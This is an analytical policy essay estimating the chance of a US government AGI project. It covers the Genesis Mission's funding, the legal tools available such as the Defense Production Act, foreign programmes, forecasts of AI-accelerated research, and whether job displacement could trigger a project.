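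Companies take part by agreement. The department named 24 of them as partners in December 2025, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that has studied the mission in detail, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia among the organisations that signed memorandums of understanding. The department expects members of a related consortium to contribute computing power, expertise or the use of their models in return for access to its data and facilities. In the original Manhattan Project the government paid for the factories and told companies what to make in them, but nothing in Trump's order lets officials tell a frontier laboratory what to build.

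The order also provided no money. Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, reported that the Department of Energy announced $320 million in awards that December, though it had opened some of them to applicants in 2024, before the mission existed. A second round offered about $293 million. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists the 278 projects selected in July, which involve 342 institutions. Universities lead 168 and companies only 19. The largest project, worth $60 million over three years, aims to deliver nuclear plants faster and make them cheaper to run.

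In October, the Department of Energy added 12 larger awards worth $159 million, which helped bring the first year's total to 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Even if none of these sums overlap, they total only $772 million. That is 0.6 per cent of the $128 billion a year needed to match the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy, and is what the four biggest American technology companies invest in about nine hours.

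The mission could still grow. Darío Gil, the official who runs it, declined to tell FedScoop how much it would cost. In his 2027 budget, Trump asked for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum computing office that would support the mission and build more supercomputers. Before the July awards, IFP reported that the House of Representatives had signalled it wouldn't include the extra money and that the Senate hadn't decided. The administration had also proposed cutting the department's Office of Science, which has a budget of around $8 billion, by 7 per cent in 2026. That cut would be about $560 million a year, almost as much as the first two rounds of awards.

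### Why Genesis is not an AGI project

IFP objected to Trump's comparison because the Manhattan Project had one goal and this mission has 26. It wanted the department to choose a few priorities and measure its progress, so that Congress would have a reason to pay for them. The mission also isn't aimed at AGI, since the department could meet all 26 challenges without building a machine that matches people at essentially all cognitive work.

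Gil told FedScoop that people overlook that "it's AI for something", meaning science and engineering. IFP thinks even "AI for science" is too narrow, because the department also wants to use AI for permits, nuclear clean-up and its own paperwork. IFP expects many of the challenges to need specially built models. The result would look more like Drexler's collection of specialised services than a single general system.

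There is some evidence on the other side. Zhang reported that a consortium led by Argonne National Laboratory received $30 million to build "self-improving" AI models for science, and AI that improves itself is one of the most discussed routes to superintelligence. But the $150 million that Congress had provided for steps towards such models was mainly for paying people to clean and prepare scientific data. Secure computers, government data and agreements with the leading laboratories would help a later president who wanted an AGI project, but that president would still have to find the chips, and the mission has few compared with the companies.

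The department's October announcement describes "Super Intelligence" that will help to extract rare earths and design microchips. The projects remained ordinary scientific ones, and the new term is no evidence of a change in direction. Trump had ordered departments in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

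Trump's stated reasons for the mission were scientific discovery, national security, energy, workforce productivity, a better return on public research money and American technological dominance. He presented higher productivity as a benefit and didn't mention the workers it might displace. One of the mission's 26 challenges, on manufacturing, aims in part to create American jobs. On the mission's website, *Genesis Mission*, the Department of Energy describes it as "AI for discovery, not automation", although Trump's order includes AI agents that automate research.

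When Gil asked Congress for support, he based his case on rivalry with other countries. He warned that if an adversary adopted these methods first, its scientists would become 1,000 times better, rather than 10 per cent better. The Biden administration had planned a similar programme, which shows that the idea can appeal to a government without much job displacement and without Trump as president.

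### Official checks on the frontier laboratories

The administration came closer to controlling frontier AI through its decisions about finished models. In July 2026 CNBC reported that the White House was deciding which organisations could use restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). Anthropic had previously decided for itself who could use Mythos, its cybersecurity model. The White House called the new arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

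In October, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department also runs a review process for new models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have used for their best ones. This process too is formally voluntary, and outsiders can't easily judge how demanding the government's tests are. In September, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it.

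Deciding who may use a finished model is a form of control, and a company that wants government contracts may find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request. But the companies still choose what to train and pay for it themselves. A government could restrict dangerous models this way for years without starting a project of its own.

Officials disagree about how much further to go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has encouraged some oversight, while others, including the White House technology adviser David Sacks, are wary of anything that might slow the companies down. Carter reported that Bessent and Vice President JD Vance would join the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to make its recommendations. Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the force, told Curi that everyone agreed "we need to win". He suggested that the force might divide the regulation of AI among several agencies, which would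 be an unlikely first step towards a single state project.

### Programmes outside the United States

Most other governments are trying to catch up with American and Chinese companies, and they usually support several developers instead of running one project. In August 2025, for example, South Korea chose five teams, led by companies such as LG and SK Telecom, to build domestic AI models. It gave them chips and data, planned to eliminate the weaker teams in stages, and asked for at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. The state has real influence over these companies, but, as its target shows, it isn't trying to reach AGI first.

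In February 2025 the European Union announced €20 billion for "gigafactories", which are data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared the plan to CERN, the European physics laboratory, because researchers and companies would share the machines. Britain has set aside up to £500 million for a sovereign AI unit, and in 2024 India approved about $1.25 billion for subsidised chips, domestic models and training. These governments want faster growth and less dependence on foreign technology.

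Japan's government has planned to spend about ¥1 trillion, or more than $6 billion, over five years to help companies develop domestic AI, including models for robots. Its reasons are almost the opposite of those in the forecast. The country's workforce is shrinking, and officials want machines to do work for which employers can't find people. A shortage of workers can therefore lead a government to support both automation and AI without mass unemployment.

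### Where job losses appear among the reasons

American politicians have cited job losses as a reason for some proposals, but not for building AGI. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing. The department would also study ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, including nationalisation. The dangers it would look for include harm to the labour market, loss of control and misuse by foreign adversaries.

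| Programme or proposal | Aim | Control over laboratories | Main stated reasons | Job losses among them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US commission's AGI programme, 2024 | Reach AGI first | Contracts and priority orders | Rivalry with China | No |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | Double the productivity of US research | Voluntary agreements | Science, security, energy, technological dominance | No |
| EU gigafactories, 2025 | Give European developers large computers | None | Growth, independence | No |
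| South Korean model programme, 2025 | Build domestic models close to the best | State selects and funds teams | Growth, independence | No |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 2025 | Test advanced models and study nationalisation | Compulsory testing | Loss of control, foreign misuse, other harms | Yes, as one of several |
| Sanders's ownership bill, 2026 | Give the public half of AI companies | Half of the votes | Sharing the gains, protecting workers | Yes |

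Job losses come up only in proposals to restrain AI or share out its profits, not in the programmes that would make AI more capable. Hawley's November 2025 bill with Senator Mark Warner, which dealt with job losses alone, proposed only that large companies report their AI-related layoffs to the government. Ackerman (2026) may have come closest to connecting jobs with a state takeover. His column, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, warns readers that their jobs are at stake, but he doesn't want the government to speed up AI development.

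Job losses were probably not a hidden motive for these programmes, because AI had displaced too few people when they began. We can't rule that motive out from stated reasons alone, because a president who launches an AI programme has little to gain from reminding voters that AI might take their jobs. The programmes show that governments had enough reasons to spend money on AI without a wave of layoffs, but we can't infer from them how governments would behave after one.

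### The Defense Production Act

A president who decided to take charge of AGI would probably turn first to the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before others, lend money to expand production, and demand information from companies. In 2023 President Biden used the power to demand information to make developers of very large models report the results of their safety tests. Trump cancelled the requirement in January 2025. The Act also lets rival companies cooperate under government supervision with some protection from antitrust law, which could help the government pool the laboratories' chips and discoveries.

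Presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes that have little to do with war, because they have defined national defence more and more broadly. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, criticises the law as a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. A programme to build AGI before China would fit even a fairly narrow definition of national defence.

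The Act doesn't let a president seize a company. The original version allowed him to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, President Truman tried to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. He didn't rely on the Act, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize the mills. Most of the Act's remaining powers expire unless Congress renews them. The Act also doesn't let the government force researchers to stay in their jobs.

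In February 2026, the government threatened either to compel Anthropic under the Act or to label it a risk to the military supply chain. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the armed forces to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The threats were inconsistent, because compelling the company treated Claude as essential to national defence, while the label treated its maker as too dangerous to deal with.

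Hegseth chose the label, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures. Because Hegseth didn't use the Act, the courts never had to decide whether it could have forced Anthropic to comply. Companies can reject priority orders for things they don't normally supply, so Anthropic could have argued that a version of Claude without its restrictions was a different product.

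The dispute shows that a government may threaten a frontier AI lab long before job losses become severe. However, Hegseth wanted more freedom to use an existing model, and even a complete victory might not have given him any say in what Anthropic trained next.

### Other ways to take control

The government can influence AI companies by buying from them, without compelling them. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It can attach conditions on security, staff and the use of models to such contracts. A company can refuse, and the largest developers earn enough from other customers that losing a contract of this size wouldn't ruin them. Refusing is riskier if the government also tells its other suppliers to avoid the company, as the supply-chain label was meant to do.

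Export controls let the US government stop companies from sending chips or technology abroad. They can also apply inside the country, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee legally counts as exporting it. Strict controls on knowledge of how to train the best models could therefore force laboratories to keep many of their researchers away from the work. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have restricted exports of the most advanced models' weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Export controls can keep a technology secret or slow its spread, but the government can't use them to make a company build anything.

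The government could also buy or seize a company. Porcaro (2026) explains in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the Constitution lets the government take almost any private property, including shares, if it pays just compensation. It would still need the money and a law authorising the purchase. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it prepared to sell shares to the public in November. If every share carried one vote, a bare majority would cost about $700 billion at that price, more than five times the annual budget of a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Porcaro suggests that the government might be able to pay much less than the market price, but shareholders would certainly fight that in court.

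Smaller stakes are now common. Klaassen (2026) reports in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* that the US government owned shares in 40 companies by November 2026. Klaassen regards these stakes as bids for control, unlike past rescues. The terms of each deal matter far more than the number of deals, because a stake can come with a board seat or a veto over important decisions, but it can also leave the managers in charge, as at Intel.

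A government can demand much more from a company that would otherwise fail. In 2008 the Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG $85 billion, and the government received almost 80 per cent of the company. Congress has since barred the Federal Reserve from making emergency loans designed to save a single firm, so a similar rescue of an AI laboratory would probably need a new law. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief raised the idea of a federal guarantee for AI investment and quickly withdrew it. Sacks replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because the country had at least five major developers and others would replace any that failed. His argument would be much weaker if all the major developers ran out of money at once.

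New legislation could remove most of these limits. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of the country's bomb-making material and made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. Congress passed the act a year after the Manhattan Project succeeded. During the war, the government had relied instead on contracts, emergency powers and a large secret budget. A president could likewise begin an AGI project under existing law, but would probably need Congress to pass a new law to keep private companies out permanently.

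### What a fully centralised project might look like

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make AGI development less dangerous if the US government puts it into one project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether such a project is likely or desirable.

She suggests that the government might stop private companies from training frontier models without nationalising them or banning the work. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of supplies essential to national defence. Suppose that training a leading model takes 500,000 of the newest chips, and manufacturers deliver 2 million a year. If the project claimed 1.8 million of them, only 200,000 would be left, so no other developer could buy enough new chips that year to train a leading model.

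Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers dispute whether a president could do this in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, a president must first find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise get enough without serious disruption. Companies also already own millions of chips, some of them in other countries, so the project would have to take over existing data centres as well as new deliveries. The ban would weaken as researchers found ways to train good models with fewer chips.

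Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Hastings-Woodhouse would model the system for urgent warnings on CRITIC, an American intelligence system that in its first year cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour.

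Any technical employee could stop a training run immediately, much as a worker at a Toyota factory can halt the production line while somebody investigates a fault. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. She recognises that a spy or saboteur could abuse the power to stop a run. Staff could instead request a pause that a separate team must quickly review, but that might be too slow if a model became dangerous within minutes.

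The project's leaders would also need permission to continue at four points: before training a model, after its initial training, before using it internally and before giving it new powers. Each time, the technical teams would have to present evidence that the next step was safe, and a board of experts would then have to approve that step by more than a simple majority. Hastings-Woodhouse expects pauses to be necessary because nobody yet knows how to make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's.

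A single national project has the clear advantage that it could apply the same safety rules to all the work in the country, whereas companies may loosen theirs if a less careful competitor gets ahead. But it would still have foreign competitors, and a president who had started it to beat China would be under great pressure to ignore a board that kept telling the project to stop.

For that reason, Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board legal authority over the most important decisions. A president who used only the Defense Production Act could start sooner, but his project would have no board unless he created one, and he could overrule it.

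## How likely the project is, and whether displacement would cause it

A US president could start an AGI project under existing law, and forecasters have mostly put the chance of some kind of government takeover of AI development between 10 and 40 per cent. It is much harder to say whether job losses would be the reason for such a project. Better AI makes both mass layoffs and a government project more likely, so the two could easily happen together without either affecting the other.

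### How better AI could cause both

A project might be more likely in futures with heavy displacement even if displacement did nothing to cause it. An example with invented numbers shows how.

Imagine 1,000 possible futures. AI becomes very capable in half of them. Heavy displacement occurs in 60 per cent of the futures with very capable AI and in 10 per cent of the others, where cheap robots might be enough to cause it. Governments start an AGI project in 20 per cent of the futures with very capable AI and in 2 per cent of the others, and job losses don't affect their decision.

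| Kind of future | Number of futures | Number with an AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI, heavy displacement | 300 | 60 |
| Strong AI, little displacement | 200 | 40 |
| Weaker AI, heavy displacement | 50 | 1 |
| Weaker AI, little displacement | 450 | 9 |

Of the 350 futures with heavy displacement, 61 have a project, or about 17 per cent. Of the 650 with little displacement, 49 have one, or about 8 per cent. Projects are more than twice as common alongside heavy displacement even though job losses have no effect at all in this example. Job losses are just a sign of strong AI, which is present in 86 per cent of the futures with heavy displacement and only 31 per cent of the others. Somebody who could see only the jobs and the projects might well conclude that job losses led to the projects.

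To give displacement a real effect, we can change one number, the chance of a project when AI is strong and displacement is heavy.

| Chance of a project with strong AI and heavy displacement | Effect of displacement | Projects among futures with heavy displacement | Projects among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Makes a project less likely | 13% | 8% |
| 20% | None | 17% | 8% |
| 30% | Makes a project more likely | 26% | 8% |

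At 30 per cent, 91 futures have both heavy displacement and a project. Governments would have started 61 of those projects anyway, so displacement caused only 30. Comparing the 26 per cent chance of a project with heavy displacement to the 8 per cent chance without it would exaggerate displacement's effect. Displacement raises the chance by ten percentage points when AI is strong and has no effect otherwise.

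Displacement could make a project less likely if angry voters forced the government to slow AI down. Since most American voters want AI to slow down, a negative effect is at least as plausible as a positive one. If displacement cut the chance of a project under strong AI from 20 to 15 per cent, projects would still be more common in futures with heavy displacement. That would stop being true only if the chance fell below about 8.5 per cent.

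The best test would compare countries with equally good AI but different amounts of displacement. Firms in many rich countries can use the same models, and some of those countries make it much harder to dismiss people. If only the countries with mass layoffs started projects, job losses would be a plausible cause. But only the United States and China have enough chips for a serious attempt, and they differ in too many other ways for comparing them to show much.

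Dates would be better evidence of whether displacement caused the project. If officials had drawn up plans and asked for money before the layoffs began, the layoffs couldn't have been the original reason. A project could also cause displacement, because if it sped up AI, people would lose their jobs sooner.

### Whether AGI would arrive before mass layoffs

Job losses can lead to an AGI project only if they come early enough for a government to respond before companies reach AGI on their own. Evidence from November 2026 suggests there may not be time.

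The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

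The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the whole argument.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much more. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

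Cotra's calculation treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods, so their growth rates add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better methods used to contribute 3 units of growth a year and computing power 2, for a total of 5. For the total to reach 10 while computing power still contributes 2, methods have to contribute 8, about 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra's own range for this step is two to three times.

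Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of their product, so going two to three times as fast with the same computing power takes four to nine times as much work. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the higher speed, so Cotra thinks AI may by now need to make researchers about ten times as productive. Her estimate is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain.

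If Cotra is even roughly right, AI has transformed work at a frontier laboratory while US unemployment is still about 4 per cent. The forecast assumes that job losses come first, but the laboratories are getting much better at building AGI before the rest of the economy has lost many jobs.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier in response to METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much. The term means that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such a system could automate all white-collar work and would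 certainly count as AGI.

They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, even if AI doesn't speed up research any further. Extending the gains reported by staff gives mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulated futures that match the speed-up they infer from METR's report. The median is later when they also require a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

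If AGI arrives before 2028, displacement has only about a year to grow enough to frighten Congress. Most firms need longer than that to reorganise, so mass layoffs would come after AGI. A government might then nationalise the AI companies to share out their income or control their systems, or even race to build superintelligence. But the job losses would come too late to cause a project to build AGI.

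### Reasons to expect slower AGI or faster layoffs

METR's estimate covers one company and depends on how METR analyses the data. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different choices of analysis and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, such as fixing a program until it passes its tests. AI may be improving more slowly at work that is harder to score, like deciding which product to launch or calming an angry client.

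This kind of unevenness would fit the forecast well, because AI could replace many programmers and bookkeepers while remaining too unreliable at other work to count as AGI. Governments would then have some years to react.

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have also changed a great deal in one year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the move from fully automated coding to superintelligence would have happened between late 2027 and mid-2029. Leaving aside AI's help with research, they expected it to take even longer because growth in computing power and staff would slow.

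As late as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had barely changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4 per cent chance to the speed-up they inferred from METR's report three months later. After such a large surprise from faster progress, forecasters could get another from slower progress.

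*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, had already argued that fast progress would be temporary. The length of task that AI could complete, measured by the time it takes a person, was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The essay predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. A developer that raises this share from 1 to 50 per cent gets fifty times as much reinforcement learning from the same budget, but it can't get another fiftyfold increase by raising the share further.

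The slowdown hadn't appeared at Anthropic by October. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, and there is still a year left for the essay's prediction to come true.

Layoffs could also come sooner than they did with past technologies. A recession in 2027 might push firms to make cuts they have been putting off, and AI agents might do much of the reorganising. Job cuts that employers blamed on AI jumped in November, which could be an early sign of this or just one unusual month.

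The forecast is most likely to come true if AI becomes good enough to replace many office workers by about 2028 and then takes another five or ten years to reach AGI. Even then, a government's chances of success would depend on what was delaying AGI. If laboratories were short of chips or electricity, a government could help by pooling what they had, but if nobody knew which methods would work, a crash programme would probably waste most of its money.

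### What set off earlier crash programmes

| Programme | What set it off | Time before launch | Average unemployment in the launch year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1941 | Fear of a German bomb | 26 months from Einstein's letter | 9.9% |
| Apollo's Moon landing goal, 1961 | The first Soviet cosmonaut | 6 weeks | 6.7% |
| Fifth Generation (Japan), 1982 | A wish to lead in computing | About 3 years of planning | 2.4% |
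| Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983 | Japan's programme and Soviet military power | About 2 years from Japan's announcement | 9.6% |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | Covid | 2 months from the declaration of a pandemic | 8.1% |
| New Deal public works, 1933 | Mass unemployment | More than 3 years from the stock market crash | 24.9% |

All four American technology programmes began in years of fairly high unemployment, but foreign rivals set off three of them and a virus set off the fourth. Their timing therefore doesn't show that job losses lead to crash programmes.

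Japan's Fifth Generation project spent about $400 million over ten years trying to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. The trade ministry wanted Japanese companies to lead the computer industry instead of following IBM. It also hoped that intelligent machines would help an ageing society and raise productivity in services. Japan had very little unemployment at the time, so if anything the ministry was worried about having too few workers.

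The Strategic Computing Initiative is a weak precedent for the forecast. DARPA announced this large machine intelligence programme within a year of US unemployment reaching 10.8 per cent at the end of 1982, the highest rate since the 1930s. But high interest rates had caused most of the unemployment, and DARPA justified the programme by pointing to Japanese competition and military uses. It promised a driverless vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles.

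Britain also responded to Japan in 1983, with the Alvey research programme. Japan's AI programme had prompted at least two others within about two years. A Chinese AGI project would probably predict an American one much better than any rise in unemployment would.

Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop covid vaccines, had the same cause as the job losses that preceded it. The virus pushed unemployment to almost 15 per cent in April 2020 and led the government to launch the programme in May. The job losses probably made officials more impatient, because a vaccine would let people go back to work. An AGI project would make it harder for workers displaced by AI to do so.

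Mass unemployment led to huge public projects under the New Deal, President Roosevelt's response to the Depression. The Works Progress Administration employed more than 3 million people at its peak in 1938, building roads, schools and airports. Officials often chose hand tools over machinery so that a project would need more workers. A government trying to create jobs today would have little reason to spend money on machines that do people's jobs.

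However, some of the money went to advanced technology. In June 1933 Roosevelt set aside $238 million of public works funds for warships, including the aircraft carriers *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*. In 2009 Congress's stimulus law provided the first $400 million for ARPA-E, an agency that funds energy research. Both examples suggest that job losses could contribute to an AGI project by making governments willing to spend more, which would let officials fund technology they already wanted, though neither example was a crash programme. Warships were easier to justify as job creation than an AGI project would be, because shipyards employ a lot of people, whereas much of the cost of an AI data centre goes on chips.

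US unemployment has reached 10 per cent in four periods since 1930: the Depression, 1982–83, 2009 and 2020. Job losses were not the main trigger for a crash programme to develop a new technology in any of them. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for small samples, gives a rough estimate of the chance that they will be in the next such period. It adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, which gives (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 17 per cent. This is probably too high, because most of it comes from the rule's starting assumption of even odds.

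Mass unemployment would also have to arrive before AGI. If the chance of that is 20 per cent, which seems high, the chance that it happens and leads to a crash technology programme is about 3 per cent, and the programme might not be for AGI. But machines didn't cause any of the four earlier periods of high unemployment, and governments might react differently if machines were the cause.

### What forecasters expect of the US government

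The most careful forecast of a government project comes from a 2025 workshop at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes how six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy made estimates, compared their reasons and then revised them. They considered "AIR-10", a system that makes leading teams' research on AI algorithms ten times as fast. Assuming the first such system appeared in the United States by the end of 2035, they estimated how likely it was "that this system is built and acquired via a [US government]-led project".

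A project counts only if the government decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model. On average, participants put the probability of such a project at 34 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 11 to 61 per cent. The policy experts averaged 40 per cent and the forecasters 28 per cent.

| Form of government-led project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% |
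| Contract with one company | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalisation of a company partway through | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% |

IAPS also gave participants a list of 35 past American innovations. The government had led 78 per cent of the megaprojects but only 23 per cent of the AI developments, so the base rate depends heavily on whether AGI is more like a megaproject or a past AI development. After seeing the data, eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates, though most didn't change them much.

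Participants who expected a government project cited national security and the government's past role in risky technology. Job losses weren't among their reasons. Four thought the government would prefer to support private companies, and another common objection was that AI might advance too quickly for the government to act.

The objection about speed has become stronger since the workshop. Cotra estimates a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity, which in one sense is already close to the AIR-10 threshold, although she thinks algorithms are improving only two or three times as fast as before. If a company crosses the threshold in 2027, the government has very little time to take charge of the work first.

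Public forecasting sites have asked broader questions. In October 2025, 82 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 20 per cent chance that the US government would take control of any US AI company or project before 2029 (*Will the US government take control of any US AI company*, 2025). Kalshi, a market where people bet real money, asked whether the government would take operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030. In mid-2026, Octagon AI, a site that analyses such markets, reported a price implying a 40 per cent chance. But people had traded only 419 contracts, each paying at most a dollar, so the price reflects very little money.

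On Manifold, where people bet play money, the market *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* stood at 23 per cent in September 2025. Another market, on whether the US government would take control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030, stood at 37 per cent in November 2024. The site linked a 15-point rise in that second market to the publication of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, although the essay changed neither the law nor the government's plans.

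The closest forecasting question to a government AGI project is Metaculus' question on whether the research group that develops the first AGI will be "part of a nationalized organization". In December 2024, 69 forecasters put the chance at 12 per cent. IAPS cites a similar Metaculus forecast of 13 per cent for a government project developing "transformative AI".

Forecasts are much higher when the question is worded more loosely. In Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024), the forecast for "soft nationalization" of any frontier AI company was 75 per cent, though only three people had made forecasts. A question about "ownership or control" might also resolve as yes if the government took a large stake in a company, even if it had no say over research. That could matter soon, because President Trump spoke favourably of a partnership with AI companies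 in June, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The chance that the United States starts an AGI Manhattan Project before companies reach AGI is probably 10 to 15 per cent. This is well below the workshop's 34 per cent because companies are now closer to AGI and spend far more than the government would, and because a contract with one company needn't involve a concentrated national effort. There is perhaps a 1 or 2 per cent chance that the project happens and wouldn't have happened without job losses. These figures are judgements, and a Chinese crash programme or a war over Taiwan could make the first one much too low.

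None of these forecasts tests whether job losses would make a project more likely. Forecasters could be asked for the chance of a project if unemployment passes 10 per cent and the chance if it doesn't, but the answers could differ simply because strong AI makes both job losses and a project more likely, as in the example of the 1,000 futures. It would be better to specify the same level of AI capability in both questions. If forecasters then gave the same probability for high and low unemployment, it would mean they expected job losses to make no difference.
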